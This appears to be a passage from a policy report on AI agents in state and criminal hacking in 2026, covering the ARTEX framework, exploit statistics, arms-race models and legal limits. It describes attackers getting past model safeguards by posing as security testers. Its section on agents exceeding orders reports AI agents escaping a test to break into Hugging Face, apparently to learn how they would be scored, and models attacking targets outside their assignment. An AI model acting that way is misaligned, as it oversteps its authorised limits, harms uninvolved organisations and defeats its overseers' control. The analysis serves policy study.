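Google changed its conclusion about autonomy on 16 November, after its analysts found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system compared popular web programs before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google's finding that hackers had done this "without a human in the loop for the first time". The system exploited flaws that already had patches, so it succeeded only against owners who had not yet installed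 them.

No government link is apparent here either. The system's files contained comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Either a Russian intelligence service or a Russian-speaking thief might want to break into a French media company.

Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of that report. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* gives only the lower figure. Google sells defences against such attacks, so its forecast calls for some caution, although its September report had been restrained on the same question.

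### ARTEX

The clearest evidence of state-linked groups using AI agents involves ARTEX, a free tool meant for security testers. A developer called Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. An operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal, and it divides the work among several agents. It has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one from a company such as DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic.

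The developer removed the original tool on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. The Record identified the developer as a Chinese security engineer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

Investigators described three prominent campaigns in October:

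| Targets | Suspected attacker | Link to a state | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministries, defence and chip companies, telecoms | Vapor Panda | China-linked, according to CrowdStrike | Nine confirmed intrusions, perhaps 140 |
| Customers of ConnectWise's backup service | Storm-0940 | China-linked, according to Microsoft | More than 2,250 customers exposed |
| South Korean financial companies | Probably one person in China | None confirmed | Data on about 67,000 people stolen |

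The first campaign is the most relevant to espionage. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October and in 11 days targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike, the American security company that found the campaign, had followed the group since 2021 and had never seen it use AI tools.

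CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine organisations. It later told CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. Some newspapers reported many more victims. Madata's *Η κινεζική ομάδα Vapor Panda πίσω από κυβερνοεπιθέσεις σε υπουργεία Εξωτερικών* reported that the group had apparently breached about 200 state bodies, but that figure covers all the group's targets, including companies, whether or not they were breached.

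A person still ran the operation. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at important moments, much as Anthropic had described a year earlier. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

One intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens for planning alone, which may have cost only about $17. That estimate uses AISI's price of $1.19 for a long simulated attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and assumes that each attempt used the full 100 million tokens allowed.

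The agents did not need new flaws to break in. In an intrusion at a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent login keys from 2022, which probably nobody had changed since, and another from a 2024 leak. The agent used them to read officials' email and reach the internal network. Greece's cybersecurity chief, Michalis Bletsas, has blamed a known Chinese group for a breach at the foreign ministry. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* links that breach to this intrusion, but CrowdStrike did not name the Greek body.

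This suggests a use for AI that has little to do with Mythos. An intelligence service that has collected passwords for years may have far more of them than its staff can try. Cheap agents can try them and find the ones that still work. Vapor Panda also hit diplomatic and foreign policy organisations in South Korea, and Meyers told reporters there that AI was adding speed and scale to existing kinds of attack, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

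In a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity, hackers used ARTEX against software, industrial automation, chip and telecoms organisations in the United States and Europe. They usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, but in one case took 15 minutes. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* reports these figures and describes some failures in other ARTEX attacks. Security software stopped the agents from spreading in one network. In another, several agents seem to have overwritten each other's work. During one intrusion, test emails went to more than 1,300 employees, which is unusual in espionage.

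Google's analysts said that tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity". That trade is much better for a thief who can leave with the data before anyone reacts than for a spy service that hopes to read a ministry's mail for years. The most careful services may therefore be avoiding ARTEX or using it only on targets where they can accept losing access.

More state-linked groups are likely to build their own systems. Google found evidence in November that one Chinese-linked group was already doing so, probably for espionage. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that hackers used another open tool, CAIRN, in attacks on the American aerospace industry, but does not identify the hackers.

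### The FBI's response

In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that the ARTEX tool lets people with little expertise run several complex attacks at once, and that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that this was the fastest case, not the average.

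The attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones. The FBI attributed this choice to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when a user claims to be testing security (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*). Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos could not have stopped these attacks.

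On 30 November the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced a 90-day defensive operation called Countershift. The bureau's 55 field offices are to work with CISA and the NSA until 1 March 2027 to help large companies, small businesses, utilities, banks and local governments protect themselves before an attack, according to 李's *AI攻擊提速 FBI啟動90天全美網絡防禦行動*. Its priorities include faster defence, secure use of AI, and better checks on who or what may enter a network.

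These priorities fit the evidence, since a company that replaces old passwords removes much of what ARTEX exploits. But ninety days is very little time to do that across a country, especially with CISA short of staff. The operation is a response to attacks that the FBI could see, and it does not show that the American government has changed its own offensive plans.

### Did attacks rise with the number of flaws?

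In mid-September, by Martin's account, attacks had not yet risen in proportion to reports of flaws. Google's figures, published about two weeks later, complicate that. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and compares the flaws that hackers exploited:

| Google's count | All of 2025 | January to August 2026 |
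|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk | 28 | 75 |

The number of flaws exploited per month therefore rose by about two-thirds. Google reported in November that disclosures and exploits had both nearly doubled between January and August. On this measure, exploitation had roughly kept pace with discovery by the time Martin wrote, but the figures were not yet public.

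Hackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, nearly three times the 2025 monthly average, and many articles used that number. But if the first eight months averaged 11, the seven before August averaged only nine or ten. August may have been the start of a steep rise or just an unusual month, and Google has not published comparable figures for the autumn.

Google suggested that most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, because AI makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack. Defenders' discoveries can help attackers in this way. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of hackers exploited it within four days of the disclosure, and five more did within a week.

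Hackers were seen exploiting only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The research company SemiAnalysis reported that disclosures passed 100,000 in November, more than twice the total for 2025. If so, the 127 flaws exploited in 2025 were at least 0.25 percent of that year's total, almost the same share. AI seems to have greatly increased the number of known flaws without making any one of them more likely to cause harm.

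Newer flaws have also had less time to attract attackers, so the 2026 percentage may rise. But many of the new flaws may not matter much. SemiAnalysis found that monthly disclosures grew about fourfold between January and October, while disclosures of the most severe flaws grew only 2.6-fold. Quantity is a problem for attackers too. After two patches for the programming language PHP in October, people published hundreds of exploits that did not work, and defenders had to check them all.

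Attacks using AI agents appear to have risen quickly in the autumn. CrowdStrike saw about 45 in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of the increase may come from better detection, because analysts had just learned how to recognize ARTEX in a network. Agents may also be carrying out attacks that people would otherwise have carried out themselves. Determining whether the total number of attacks has risen would require a count of victims that includes those who never noticed an attack.

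### What this evidence can prove

A recovered transcript can show with little doubt that an AI agent carried out particular steps, and whether a person was directing it. It is much weaker evidence of who employed that person. "China-linked" is a security company's judgement based on evidence such as language, targets and infrastructure. Anyone can download ARTEX, so its use does not identify the attacker.

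Amazon assessed with moderate confidence that several China-linked groups were behind ARTEX attacks it had recorded. But the most prominent campaign stole access to AI models, and another tried to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Both look more like crime than espionage. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes that the FBI's November alert did not blame any government or give a total number of victims.

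Attribution is difficult even when the damage is obvious. In early November, hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators at dozens of European grocery stores in one night and spoiled the food. A former FBI official told Axios that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect", while others suggested Iran. In *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, Sabin (2026) found no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI.

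AI companies can see only how their own models are used. Anthropic would probably never have discovered GTG-1002 if the hackers had run DeepSeek on their own computers. Criminals also resell stolen access to commercial models, so a company may see only the account of an innocent customer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that investigators of a campaign against organisations in Taiwan could not tell which model the agents were using.

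Careless hackers are heavily overrepresented in the evidence. Google found exploit_agent because somebody had left a server open, and researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. An intelligence service that used a model like Mythos to find one zero-day, write a reliable exploit and quietly enter one ministry would leave little evidence. Even if the victim found the exploit, the code would not necessarily show whether a person or a model had written it. Google's count of 22 zero-days in August is therefore not a count of zero-days found by AI.

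In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test and used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning*. SemiAnalysis estimated that a similar attack would cost about $117,000 at open-model prices, which most intelligence services could afford. No published case shows a state hacker carrying out such an attack.

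American and allied operations are almost absent from these reports. Sabin's overview of state hackers names suspects from Russia, Iran, China and North Korea. Yet Cyber Command alone reported more than 8,000 missions in 2025, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive work by June 2026. Many of the companies that publish the best evidence are American, and they mainly protect Western customers. If the NSA used Mythos to break into a network in Iran, the intrusion would appear in these reports only if the victim noticed it and told a company willing to publish.

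## Whether this is an arms race, and what the dangers are

The United States and China may both be buying AI for offensive cyber operations in the same year simply because it has become available. So far the public record fits that explanation better than an arms race. Eight months is too short to rule out a race, though, and by the end of 2026 China's security minister was citing American AI models as a threat, while American officials were citing Chinese hackers. Several of the dangers people associate with a race would exist either way.

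### Racing and modernising

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces unusually fast because of what the other side is doing. A fast change is not an arms race if each side would have made it whatever the others did, as when almost every army replaced typewriters with computers.

Craig and Valeriano (2016), in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, asked whether pairs of hostile states were building up their cyber forces rapidly and in competition with each other. Earlier researchers had often counted a military build-up as rapid if spending or personnel grew by at least 8 percent a year for three years running. States do not publish counts of their exploits, so Craig and Valeriano used budgets, staff numbers and whatever other data they could find.

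Their first pair was the United States and Iran. Cyber Command's budget rose from $124 million in 2010 to $447 million in 2014, while total American defence spending fell every year. Iran's cyber security budget rose from $3.4 million in 2013 to $19.8 million in 2015. The rivalry sharpened after Stuxnet came to light in 2010. The program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, had destroyed 984 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, about a fifth of the total. In January 2012 the head of American intelligence warned that Iran's cyber abilities were growing. Iran set up a national cyber council that March, and in August it attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco, deleting data from around 30,000 computers. The largest increases in American cyber budgets came after 2012.

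The sequence is suggestive, but Cyber Command was new in 2010 and would probably have grown quickly even without Iran. Craig and Valeriano accept that they cannot show that one state's build-up caused the other's, and that Russia or China may explain more of the American spending than Iran does.

The motive is clearer in the second pair, North and South Korea. The South created a cyber command in 2010 after an attack it blamed on the North, and its defence ministry gave the northern threat as the reason. But the measurements are worse, because the figures for North Korean hackers come from defectors and South Korean news organisations, and the South's build-up is measured by its number of encrypted web servers, which also rises as online shopping grows.

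The answers to the same two questions are mixed for 2026. The Pentagon asked for 36 percent more for cyberspace activities, but that is one year's request, and Cyber Command expects spending on its AI project to fall after fiscal 2027. American officials say they are competing with foreign hackers, but they planned most of their known programmes before April. Spending may also be the wrong measure, because rivals can race to have better weapons as well as more of them, and a better weapon sometimes costs less. If an agency replaced a year of manual searching with a $20,000 run of a model, its budget would hardly change.

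### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants a war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state that arms to protect itself can make others less safe, so that they arm too and nobody gains, a problem known as the security dilemma. Jervis argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when others cannot tell a state's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

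AI models that find software flaws are very hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Britain has a good defensive reason for training agents to attack its own systems under its Cyber Shield plan, but a Russian official could reasonably expect the same agents to work against Russian systems.

Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). An attack on a power grid can take months to prepare, so a military that wants the option has to get into the network long before a crisis. A state that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break into a rival's networks, because that is one of the best ways to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. In either case, the victim may assume the worst and break into the intruder's networks in return.

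How much reassurance could help depends on what states want. Craig and Valeriano's *Realism and Cyber Conflict* contrasts defensive realists, who think most states want to keep what they have, with offensive realists, who think states seek as much power as they can get. If the offensive realists are right, an intelligence service would use a model like Mythos for attack even if it knew its rivals were not doing so.

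### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, wrote one of the first mathematical models of an arms race. For two states with arms levels x and y, the first state's level changes at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

and the second state has the same equation with x and y exchanged. The term ky is the reaction to the rival's arms. The term ax is the drag from cost and fatigue, which grows as a state acquires more weapons. The constant g covers every reason to arm that does not depend on the rival's present level, such as an old grievance or a useful new technology.

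Suppose both states start with no arms, and that a = 0.8 and g = 1. If k = 0.6, each state's arms grow until the drag cancels the other two terms. Because x equals y throughout, that happens when 0.8x = 0.6x + 1, so both settle at 5. If k = 0.9, the reaction is stronger than the drag, and both grow without limit. If k = 0, neither state reacts to the other, and both settle at 1.25.

| Years | No reaction (k = 0) | Mild reaction (k = 0.6) | Strong reaction (k = 0.9) |
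|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 63.9 |

The units are arbitrary and nobody has measured k for cyber forces, but the model still helps in interpreting 2026. Both states arm in all three columns, so investment by both America and China does not show that either is reacting to the other. The columns also differ little after one year, so even with perfect figures it would be hard to tell by December whether the April reports had started a runaway race or a brief round of modernisation.

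### What rivals can see

Richardson's reaction term assumes that each state can see what weapons the other has. Satellites could photograph missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't detect stored exploits. A government that revealed an exploit would risk making it useless, because the target could then patch the flaw.

Secrecy can slow a race. If k is 0.9 but each state notices only half of what its rival has, the effective reaction falls to 0.45 and both settle at about 2.9. But secrecy can also lead states to overestimate their rivals. If k is 0.6 and each state thinks its rival has 50% more than it does, the effective reaction rises to 0.9 and the race has no limit. American politicians overestimated the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in its favour. It had far fewer long-range missiles than they feared.

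A state may also stop estimating and assume the worst, whatever its rival does. In the model, this raises g but does not change k. In the example with k = 0.6, doubling g to 2 makes both states settle at 10 instead of 5, so they waste money but do not enter a runaway spiral.

Public reports from AI laboratories might provide some of the missing information. China's intelligence services can read about what Mythos did to Firefox, and American officials can read the British and American tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each side therefore has a fairly good idea of what the other country's companies have published, but not of how many flaws the other's agencies hold, which networks they have entered, or whether they secretly have a better model.

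The reports may also exaggerate what the models can do. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called Anthropic's results a "highlight reel" and pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how often Mythos reports flaws that do not exist. Researchers testing similar models found that a model that catches nearly every real flaw may also report convincing but nonexistent flaws in code that is already fixed. A skilled agency can discard these false findings, but a rival that sees only the successes may think the agency has far more working exploits than it does.

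In April, governments everywhere, including those of Russia, Israel and India, also learned from the reports that a language model could write exploits for ordinary software. This gave each of them a reason to invest even if it had no quarrel with Washington. In Richardson's model, that is a rise in g. It would be a stronger sign of a reaction if a government changed its plans after learning what a rival's agencies, rather than its companies, were doing. The Financial Times report about the NSA could have that effect in Beijing. So far a Chinese security expert has quoted it in the state press, but no known Chinese programme cites it.

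### How long a secret flaw stays secret

AI could also change how long states can keep the flaws they already hold. The best data come from RAND, an American research organisation, which obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group it called BUSBY. The group developed them between 2002 and 2016, and RAND treated it as a stand-in for a government. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports two figures that people often quote together but that measure different things.

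The first figure, 5.76 percent a year, is a median. The researchers divided the records into one-year periods, calculated what share of the group's flaws outsiders had found and disclosed by the end of each, then removed those flaws from the stock. The share varied a lot from year to year. It also depended on the length of the period, ranging from under 1 percent for 90 days to about 40 percent for the full 14 years.

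The second figure is an average life of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. It comes from a statistical model of 127 of the exploits, which assumes that a flaw is equally likely to become public at any age. That assumption implies a loss rate of about 14.5 percent a year, much higher than 5.7 percent. The rates differ mainly because the model leaves out many of the exploits, including those whose fate was uncertain, and because a median gives little weight to unusually bad years. Lifespans varied widely, with a quarter of the flaws becoming public within 18 months and a quarter lasting more than nine and a half years.

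Either figure gives an estimate of how many secret flaws an agency would hold. If it finds g flaws and loses a fraction c of its stock each year, the stock grows until losses equal new finds, at g/c flaws. An agency that finds 10 flaws a year would end up with about 175 if it loses 5.7 percent of its stock each year, or about 69 if it loses 14.5 percent.

Now suppose AI makes everyone ten times better at finding flaws, so that g and c both rise tenfold. The factor of ten is an assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, though Mozilla did find over ten times as many flaws with Mythos as with an earlier model.

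| Loss rate used | New flaws a year | Lost each year | Stock | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's yearly share | 10 | 5.7% | 175 | 17.5 years |
| The same, ten times faster | 100 | 57% | 175 | 21 months |
| Based on RAND's average life | 10 | 14.5% | 69 | 6.9 years |
| The same, ten times faster | 100 | 145% | 69 | 8 months |

At a loss rate of 145 percent, the agency replaces its whole stock about one and a half times a year. In both versions it holds as many flaws as before but must replace them ten times as fast.

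Who gets the tools first matters a great deal. If an agency with 175 flaws and the lower loss rate is the only one searching ten times faster, its stockpile reaches about 263 after a year and is still growing, whereas if only the defenders search faster, it falls to about 107 and is still shrinking. That is a good argument for giving defenders early access, as Project Glasswing does, and it also explains why an intelligence service would want the same model in the same month.

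RAND's data don't show how often rival intelligence services find the same flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND's study measured how often secret flaws became public, while critics of government secrecy worry mainly about other spies finding them. The lead researcher told a security conference that the ideal would be to compare several private collections (Ablon (2017), *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, slides). Rival services' collections might overlap more than RAND's figures suggest, because the services want to break into similar targets in similar ways, or less, because a service that already has a few flaws in a product has little reason to look for more.

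People in the trade also disagreed with the long average life. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year, with a maximum of three, in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. If he was right, an agency finding ten flaws a year would hold only about ten at a time.

### Use it or lose it

An agency can save a secret flaw for a crisis if the flaw is likely to last for years. At a loss rate of 5.7 percent a year, a flaw has about a 94 percent chance of still being secret a year later. In the faster world, that chance falls to 57 percent, or to 23 percent using the higher rate. An official who has only one flaw to get into an enemy's air defences might then want to use it before somebody fixes it.

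But any working flaw in a target is usually enough for an agency. If it has three in the same product, and each has a 57 percent chance of lasting the year, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. If each has only a 23 percent chance, the chance that at least one lasts is still about 55 percent, and the agency will find new ones in the meantime. Even before AI, an exploit development team told Ablon and Bogart that customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for at least 12 months.

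The pressure also depends on what a replacement costs. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that the Marine Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each weapon. If AI makes new exploits much cheaper, losing one will matter less, and agencies will have less reason to rush to use the ones they already have.

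So the shorter life of flaws pushes states to break into networks early, though probably not to start attacks early. Once spies have used a flaw to enter a ministry's network, they can install other ways back in that a later patch does not remove. An agency that expects to lose a flaw within eight months has a strong reason to use it now on every network it might care about later. That would mean many more hidden intruders in foreign networks, and such intrusions are what set off Buchanan's dilemma.

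### An advantage for attackers

Attackers may find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made the best-known reply to this concern in 2019, before language models could do much hacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their argument that the effect of more investment by both sides depends on how much they already invest. When investment is low, more searching helps attackers, because defenders have usually missed the flaws that an attacker finds. When it is high, defenders can plausibly find every flaw in their systems, leaving attackers none to exploit.

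Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and defenders immediately fix the ones they find.

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As both sides find more of the flaws, the attacker gains until each finds half, and loses after that. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that AI is moving software towards the bottom of this table. People and fuzzers searched only scattered parts of the world's code, so attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. AI can search far more code with much less preparation.

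The optimistic result depends on immediate fixes. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If each side finds 90 percent of 100 flaws but defenders fix only 12 percent of those they find, the attacker can still use about 80. The patched share should rise as maintainers work through the reports, but many owners will then take months to install the patches. Organisations that modernise late, the subject of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, could still be in the period that most favours attackers long after Google and Microsoft have left it.

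In *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Travis Veillon, a former marine, takes a pessimistic view of the American military's position. He argues that patches will fall further behind, so soldiers should expect to fight using networks that an enemy has already entered. For example, a supply system might stay online but send fuel to the wrong place. This is sensible advice for planners, but Veillon offers no data to show that patches are falling further behind.

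The data so far are more reassuring. The Next Web reported that the security company VulnCheck had identified 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, and that attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. That rate was roughly the same as for all flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck counts many more flaws as exploited than Google does, so its percentage is not comparable with Google's.

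A single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence may not be very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things, including relative cost, the amount of damage, and how tempting it is to attack. It argues that the aim should be to help defenders whichever side AI favours. In an arms race, however, what officials believe about the balance matters as much as the truth, because a government that thinks attackers have the advantage has more reason to attack.

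### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

If agencies break in earlier and more often, defenders will find more intruders whose purpose they cannot identify. In July 2026 an AI system attacked the Taiwanese government for four days. According to the Israeli security company Dream, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. A spy might target the nuclear agency to read its email, but someone planning to cause a blackout might also start there.

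Taiwan did not treat the attack as an act of war, and its digital ministry reported no disruption. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes meetings there that month in which people mentioned, without much alarm, the 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024. Lee regards spying, even on this scale, as no more than spying. Governments are used to living with it, which is the best reply to the fear that a misunderstood intrusion will start a war.

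That reply is strongest in peacetime. The same intruder in an air defence network looks much more threatening when troops are gathering at a border. The ARTEX attacks reached sensitive systems within hours, so AI agents could also give officials less time to decide. A spy service can do little to reassure its victim. It could avoid power stations and nuclear command systems, but those are often the targets a military most wants to be able to reach.

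### Stolen tools

EternalBlue showed the danger of a state losing control of an exploit. Shorter-lived flaws might reduce this danger, because a stolen exploit would go out of date sooner. But WannaCry used EternalBlue after a patch was already available, so the danger lasts until owners install the fix.

Losing a model could be worse than losing one exploit, because a patch can close the flaw an exploit uses, while a stolen copy of Mythos could keep finding new flaws and its owner could not retrieve it. Small Wars Journal warns that if Russia or China stole a leading model, they would need much less time to match its abilities. If an agency had trained the model further on its own secret exploits, the theft might expose those too.

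But the thief may gain a lead of only a few months over anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. The lead would probably be larger in exploit writing, where Kimi K3 was still far behind the American models in July.

### Agents that exceed their orders

A state that thinks it is in a race may also deploy AI agents before it can control them. In 2026 even the laboratories had trouble keeping their agents within set limits. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was not part of their task. The research group METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

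AISI's September result is the best evidence that a model that is better at hacking is not necessarily more obedient. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assignment in a substantial minority of runs, several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested an early version with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking turned off. That makes the result less relevant to ordinary customers, but perhaps more relevant to an intelligence agency, which would want those safeguards off.

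Even an agent that exceeds its orders in only 1 percent of operations has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 operations. An agent sent into a foreign army's supply network might follow a connection into the network of a hospital or of a country uninvolved in the dispute. The victim would take this for a deliberate attack, and the government responsible might not know it had happened.

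Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how wars other than those between great powers could encourage haste. A government at war is short of time and people, so it may choose a fast agent over one that is easier to control. They also think such wars will probably speed up competition in military AI by letting states test it in combat. But they call the path from war to a loss of control over AI the most speculative part of their argument. It depends on whether safety measures slow an agent down and how much commanders care about reliability.

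Commanders usually care a lot about keeping agents under control. An agent that acts outside its assigned target may alert the victim and lose the agency access that took months to gain, so even an agency with no concern for bystanders has a reason to restrain it. The US Army says it loosens the restrictions on its defensive agents only gradually. Officials would find it easier to abandon that caution if they believed a rival was about to get ahead.

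### Why sceptics expect less

The political scientist Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that many states have announced military cyber commands but few can run serious operations. Such operations need people, exploits, other software tools, infrastructure and an organisation to coordinate them. Smeets thinks outsiders pay too much attention to exploits and too little to people. If he is right, a ministry that buys access to the best AI model without hiring experienced operators will find plenty of software flaws but run few successful operations.

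His argument weakens as agents take over more of the operators' work. The ARTEX cases suggest that a small team can now try many more break-ins. But agents do not settle disputes between a spy chief and a general over whether to sacrifice an intelligence source, and Cyber Command's scattered AI projects show that even a large, well-funded organisation can struggle to coordinate.

Lennart Maschmeyer gives a different reason for doubt in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), based on Russian operations against Ukraine. Hackers want to act quickly, cause large effects and stay in control, but improving one usually worsens the others. The attackers who cut power to part of Ukraine in 2015 spent more than a year preparing, but the power was back within hours. NotPetya did far more damage in 2017, but it spread around the world and hit companies in Russia too.

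AI may make this trade-off less severe, because agents can study a network faster than people can, but early evidence suggests that the trade-off remains. ARTEX was fast but made noise that careful spies would avoid, and Astra was more skilled but made more attacks on the wrong targets. A military that wants a precise effect at a chosen time may still have to work slowly.

Cyber conflict has been more restrained than many people predicted. Statistical studies have linked conventional arms races with a greater risk of war, but hacking has rarely led to anything like war. A data set that Craig and Valeriano used lists only seven cyber incidents between the United States and Iran from 2001 to 2011, and 11 between the two Koreas. These pairs of states are among the most hostile in the world, yet none of the incidents started a war. Neither did Iran's attacks after Stuxnet, which hit American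 financial institutions and Saudi Aramco, according to a leaked NSA document. In the recent American operations in Venezuela and Iran, hacking supported the use of force but is not known to have caused it.

That record covers only incidents that became public, mostly from a time when few services had the skilled people to attempt much more. If hacking became easy, fear of retaliation would still restrain states, but a shortage of skilled people would not. Nobody knows how much each contributed to past restraint.

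## Attempts to limit offensive use, up to December 2026

If a shortage of skilled hackers is part of the reason states have shown restraint, rules will matter more as AI removes that shortage. No treaty prohibits governments from using AI models for hacking. The existing limits are AI companies' terms of use, each country's procedures for approving its own operations, the law of war and a few voluntary agreements. Nearly all predate Mythos, and they mostly do not restrict spying.

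### The laboratories' rules

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to break into computer systems or write malware, with an exception for testers who have the owner's consent. Governments can get separate terms. In 2024 the company said selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations". By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations. Either Anthropic dropped the ban in between, or it does not regard government-ordered operations as malicious.

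OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policy in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy forbids breaking into other people's systems, as well as national security or intelligence work without OpenAI's review and approval. An agency with that approval works under a contract, which the public usually cannot read.

These rules give the companies grounds to close accounts, but a determined foreign service can get around them. The GTG-1002 hackers, for example, told Claude they were testing security for clients. Other hackers use open-weight models, and a researcher has already used Kimi K3 to find new flaws, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

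An American agency would not need to lie to use AI for offensive operations. Only its contract could stop it, and only if the company that supplied the AI was willing to enforce that contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic in September made enforcement riskier for a company.

### Who approves an American operation

A directive that President Obama signed in 2012, and that Edward Snowden leaked the next year, required the president to approve any cyber operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. NSPM-13 replaced it in 2018 and let the defence secretary approve some of these operations. Neither document was written with AI agents in mind, and NSPM-13 is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an official approves each step an agent takes or just its goal.

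The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the 2023 version explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. A hacking agent that picks its own targets therefore does not need the special review by senior officials that a drone doing the same may need before the military can use it. The agent still needs a legal review and the usual approval for an operation.

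Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI. Congress has not passed either, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). In September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

Congress mostly learns about operations afterwards. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. An agent as fast as ARTEX could issue 72,000 commands in that time. An operation is sensitive chiefly if it has effects outside a place where American forces are already fighting and officials rate its risks as medium or high. The officials who want the operation therefore help decide whether Congress hears about it promptly.

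The intelligence committees oversee the NSA's spying and are entitled to be kept "fully and currently informed". Their members can ask hard questions in private but usually cannot tell voters the answers. When members do speak publicly, it is hard for anyone else to check what they say, as the confusion over Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems shows.

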